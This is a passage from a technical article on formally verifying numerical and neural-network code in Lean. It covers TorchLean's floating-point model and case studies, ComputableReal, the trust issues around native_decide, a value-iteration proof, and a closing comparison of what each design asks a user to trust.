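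Other links rely on certificates. An outside optimiser such as α,β-CROWN can search for tight bounds and pass them as a certificate to a checker in Lean. The checker recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes before it and rejects any certificate whose bounds are tighter than the calculation supports, so users don't have to trust the optimiser.

Users still have to trust the Python script that translates a network from the ONNX format, the outside software that bounds functions such as tanh, and that the deployed arithmetic matches IEEE32Exec. TorchLean can make this last condition an explicit assumption of any theorem about the deployed network. The assumption is false if, for instance, the deployed software replaces subnormal numbers with zero, as TensorFlow does.

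Lean can also call graphics-processor code, but Lean's kernel can't inspect that code. TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention, the fast attention method, equals standard attention. In the paper's outline, however, FlashAttention is defined as the same function as standard attention, and the settings for splitting up the work don't affect it. The proof therefore takes one step and doesn't cover rounding or the order of additions on a real chip.

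George and colleagues wrote their 32-bit model before Lean had one of its own. Someone could now try to prove that the two models agree. Such a proof would connect TorchLean's theorems to Lean's own 32-bit type, but not to graphics processors.

### TorchLean's case studies

One test used 30 robustness properties of MNIST networks, in the style of VNN-COMP.

| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
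| Intervals in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN in Lean, with imported settings | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside α-CROWN, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside α-CROWN, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

Results from outside optimisers count as proofs only after Lean has checked their bounds. The paper describes the first three rows as verified in Lean, but the checker ran on Lean's ordinary 64-bit Float, which had no logical definition at the time. The paper's sketch of the interval calculation also doesn't round outward, so rounding errors in the checker could still affect these results. The test was meant to demonstrate the interface.

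In another test, Lean checked a linear classifier of handwritten digits. It certified 318 of 360 test images against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, in about 0.03 milliseconds each.

A third test timed one stage in training a neural controller, the search for states that violate a stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec's bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

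The explicit number types also expose ordinary bugs. For example, ln(e^100) is 100 over the real numbers, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic e^100 overflows, so a direct calculation gives infinity. Classifiers often need logarithms of sums of exponentials, and programmers avoid the overflow by subtracting the largest score from every score before taking exponentials.

TorchLean's proofs cover far fewer operations than PyTorch offers. George and colleagues also leave the link to real hardware for future work, because it depends on the chip, compiler and libraries.

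### Automatic proofs about real numbers

ComputableReal, a Lean library by Alex Meiburg, attaches a program to a real-number expression. The program produces a sequence of rational lower bounds and a sequence of rational upper bounds, with Lean proofs that the bounds are valid and that both sequences converge to the expression's value. The library builds the program from the parts of the expression. For √(2 + √3), the program starts with bounds on √3, adds 2 and takes the square root.

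To prove that √2 > 4/3, the program improves its bounds until the lower bound on √2 is above 4/3. The library's page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, gives a harder example that it also proves automatically:

|√3 − 2e/π| < 0.002.

To compare two numbers, the library finds the sign of their difference. It immediately computes 4 × (1/4) − 1 as zero because both bounds are exactly 0. For √2 − √2, the bounds stay on either side of zero, so the program runs forever. It also runs forever when it has to divide by such a number. The library can therefore prove true strict inequalities, given enough time, but it can prove equalities only when every number in the expressions is rational.

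Lean accepts this test as "decidable" because it lets programmers mark a function as "partial", meaning that the function may never halt. The logic requires only that a correct answer exists, which classical logic guarantees, and the compiled program does the search. If the search never ends, Lean gets no proof. In *Discussion* (Meiburg, 2025), a thread about the library, the Lean expert Mario Carneiro said that Lean's acceptance of the test had seemed unbelievable at first.

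The kernel can't unfold the definition of a partial function, so these proofs need compiled code. Carneiro suggested limiting the number of steps the function can take. The function would then return either a proof or "not settled yet", and the kernel could run it. Meiburg tried this on small examples and it seemed to work.

ComputableReal handles the exponential function, tanh and π, but not logarithms or cosines. It could show that 1 − 2 tanh(1) is negative, which the one-neuron controller described earlier needs at the edge of its safe region. But it works only with particular numbers, so it can't prove a bound for every input in a region. LeanCert, another package on Reservoir, can prove such bounds for some formulas, and it lets users choose whether the kernel or compiled code checks the result. One of its examples uses the kernel to prove that ln 2 < 7/10.

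ComputableReal may also need updating before use. Reservoir's *computableReal* (2025) lists one version, built for Lean 4.17, and in April 2026 *Taming Real Numbers in Lean* reported that it didn't yet work with newer versions.

### What compiled code adds to the trusted base

ComputableReal's proofs use native_decide, a command that compiles a test and runs it as machine code. If the test returns "true", Lean adds that result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking.

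The user then has to trust Lean's compiler and the code behind its built-in operations, as well as the kernel. Library authors can also attach a faster replacement to a function without proving that the two agree. A mismatch can make an invalid proof possible, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that users were therefore trusting an unlimited set of compiler extensions. In the ComputableReal thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that proofs using native_decide were unusable because it makes false statements easy to prove.

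Programs that may run forever add another risk. Lean translates its programs into C, and Carneiro noted that C compilers may be allowed to assume that some loops end. An optimiser could then turn "keep searching until you find a proof, then return true" into "return true". Carneiro tried a small example with the compiler GCC, which left the loop in place. Meiburg tried to use such a loop to prove that 1 = 0, but native_decide ran without finishing. These tests are reassuring, but a later compiler could behave differently.

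Lean now shows more clearly where a proof relies on compiled code. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that each native computation would get its own named axiom, instead of the general axiom about trusting the compiler that earlier versions used. A user can list a theorem's axioms to see which calculations the kernel didn't check.

The kernel can have bugs too, and version 4.33.0 fixed several that could have made it accept a false proof. For proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, the reference manual recommends a tool named comparator. It builds the proof in a sandbox, checks that the theorem is the intended one, and can run several independently written kernels. It also rejects any axiom the user has not permitted, so a proof that uses native_decide passes only if the user allows the axiom it relies on.

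### Value iteration as a worked example

In a project on value iteration with discounted rewards, a pseudonymous Lean user called GasStationManager linked a real-number theorem to a program in a different way. AI coding tools wrote much of the proof.

The proof of convergence relies on the update being a contraction. If two sets of values differ by at most D in every state, then after one update they differ by at most γD, where γ is the discount factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated updates then converge to a single set of values, the true ones. If the starting error is D, the error after n updates is at most γ^n × D.

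Banach's theorem holds for the real numbers but not for the rationals. For example, Heron's method for √2 is a contraction on the numbers from 1 to 2. When it starts from 2, all its estimates are rational, but they approach √2, so they have no rational limit. GasStationManager therefore proved convergence for a version of value iteration over the reals, which Lean can't run, and wrote a second, runnable version over the rationals.

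A third theorem shows that the two versions give equal results for rational inputs. The update uses only addition, multiplication and the maximum. For each operation, converting the rational inputs to real numbers before calculating gives the same answer as converting the result afterwards. So the two versions agree after one step, and by induction after any number of steps. The convergence theorem therefore also applies to the rational program.

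However, the fractions keep growing. With one state, a reward of 1 per step and γ = 99/100, the value after 1,000 steps has a denominator of about 2,000 digits. Geoffrey Irving argued in the thread that the rational version added nothing, because it was exponentially slower than the algorithm people want to run. Irving preferred to prove theorems over the reals and treat them as informal evidence about floating-point programs. This approach takes less work but gives no theorem about any program that runs.

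GasStationManager's next version largely answered the objection about speed. It does each update exactly, then rounds every value to the nearest integer. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/2 per step, and the next update shrinks the accumulated error by a factor of γ. In the long run, the error is therefore at most

(1/2) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the error bound is 50. The one-state example reaches this bound. The true value is 100, but if ties round to the even number, the rounded values climb from 0 to 50 and stop there, because 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 rounds back to 50. Multiplying all rewards by a million beforehand reduces the error to 0.00005 in the original units. The stored values are then effectively fixed-point numbers and stay short.

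Most of this proof doesn't depend on the type of rounding. A floating-point version would require proving a bound on the error of a single update, and the rest of the argument would still hold.

### What a user has to trust

All of these designs depend on a correct proof checker and on a theorem that expresses what the user intended. They differ in what else the user has to trust.

| Design | What the theorem is about | What else the user trusts |
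|---|---|---|
| ComputableReal | an inequality between particular real numbers | Lean's compiler and any replacement code |
| Incone | programs that work on approximations | the conversion to Haskell, and Haskell itself |
| Value iteration over rationals or rounded values | the Lean function that runs | Lean's compiler and its integer arithmetic |
| TorchLean with exact reals | the real-number network | that rounding does not matter |
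| TorchLean with IEEE32Exec | a bit-level model of the 32-bit network | that the software and hardware match the model |
| Interval iteration in Isabelle | LLVM code | the preparation of the model, the LLVM compiler and the processor |

The Isabelle proof comes closest to covering the deployed program, because it includes the low-level LLVM code. The value-iteration proofs also cover an executable function, but they apply to the compiled program only if Lean's compiler translates that function correctly.

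For neural networks, TorchLean can provide such a theorem if the user deploys IEEE32Exec itself and trusts Lean's compiler, but IEEE32Exec is far too slow for most purposes. For a network on a graphics processor, TorchLean's theorem applies only if the chip and its software match the 32-bit model, which George and colleagues have not proved for any chip. Murray's Rocq proof does not cover the Python certifier.
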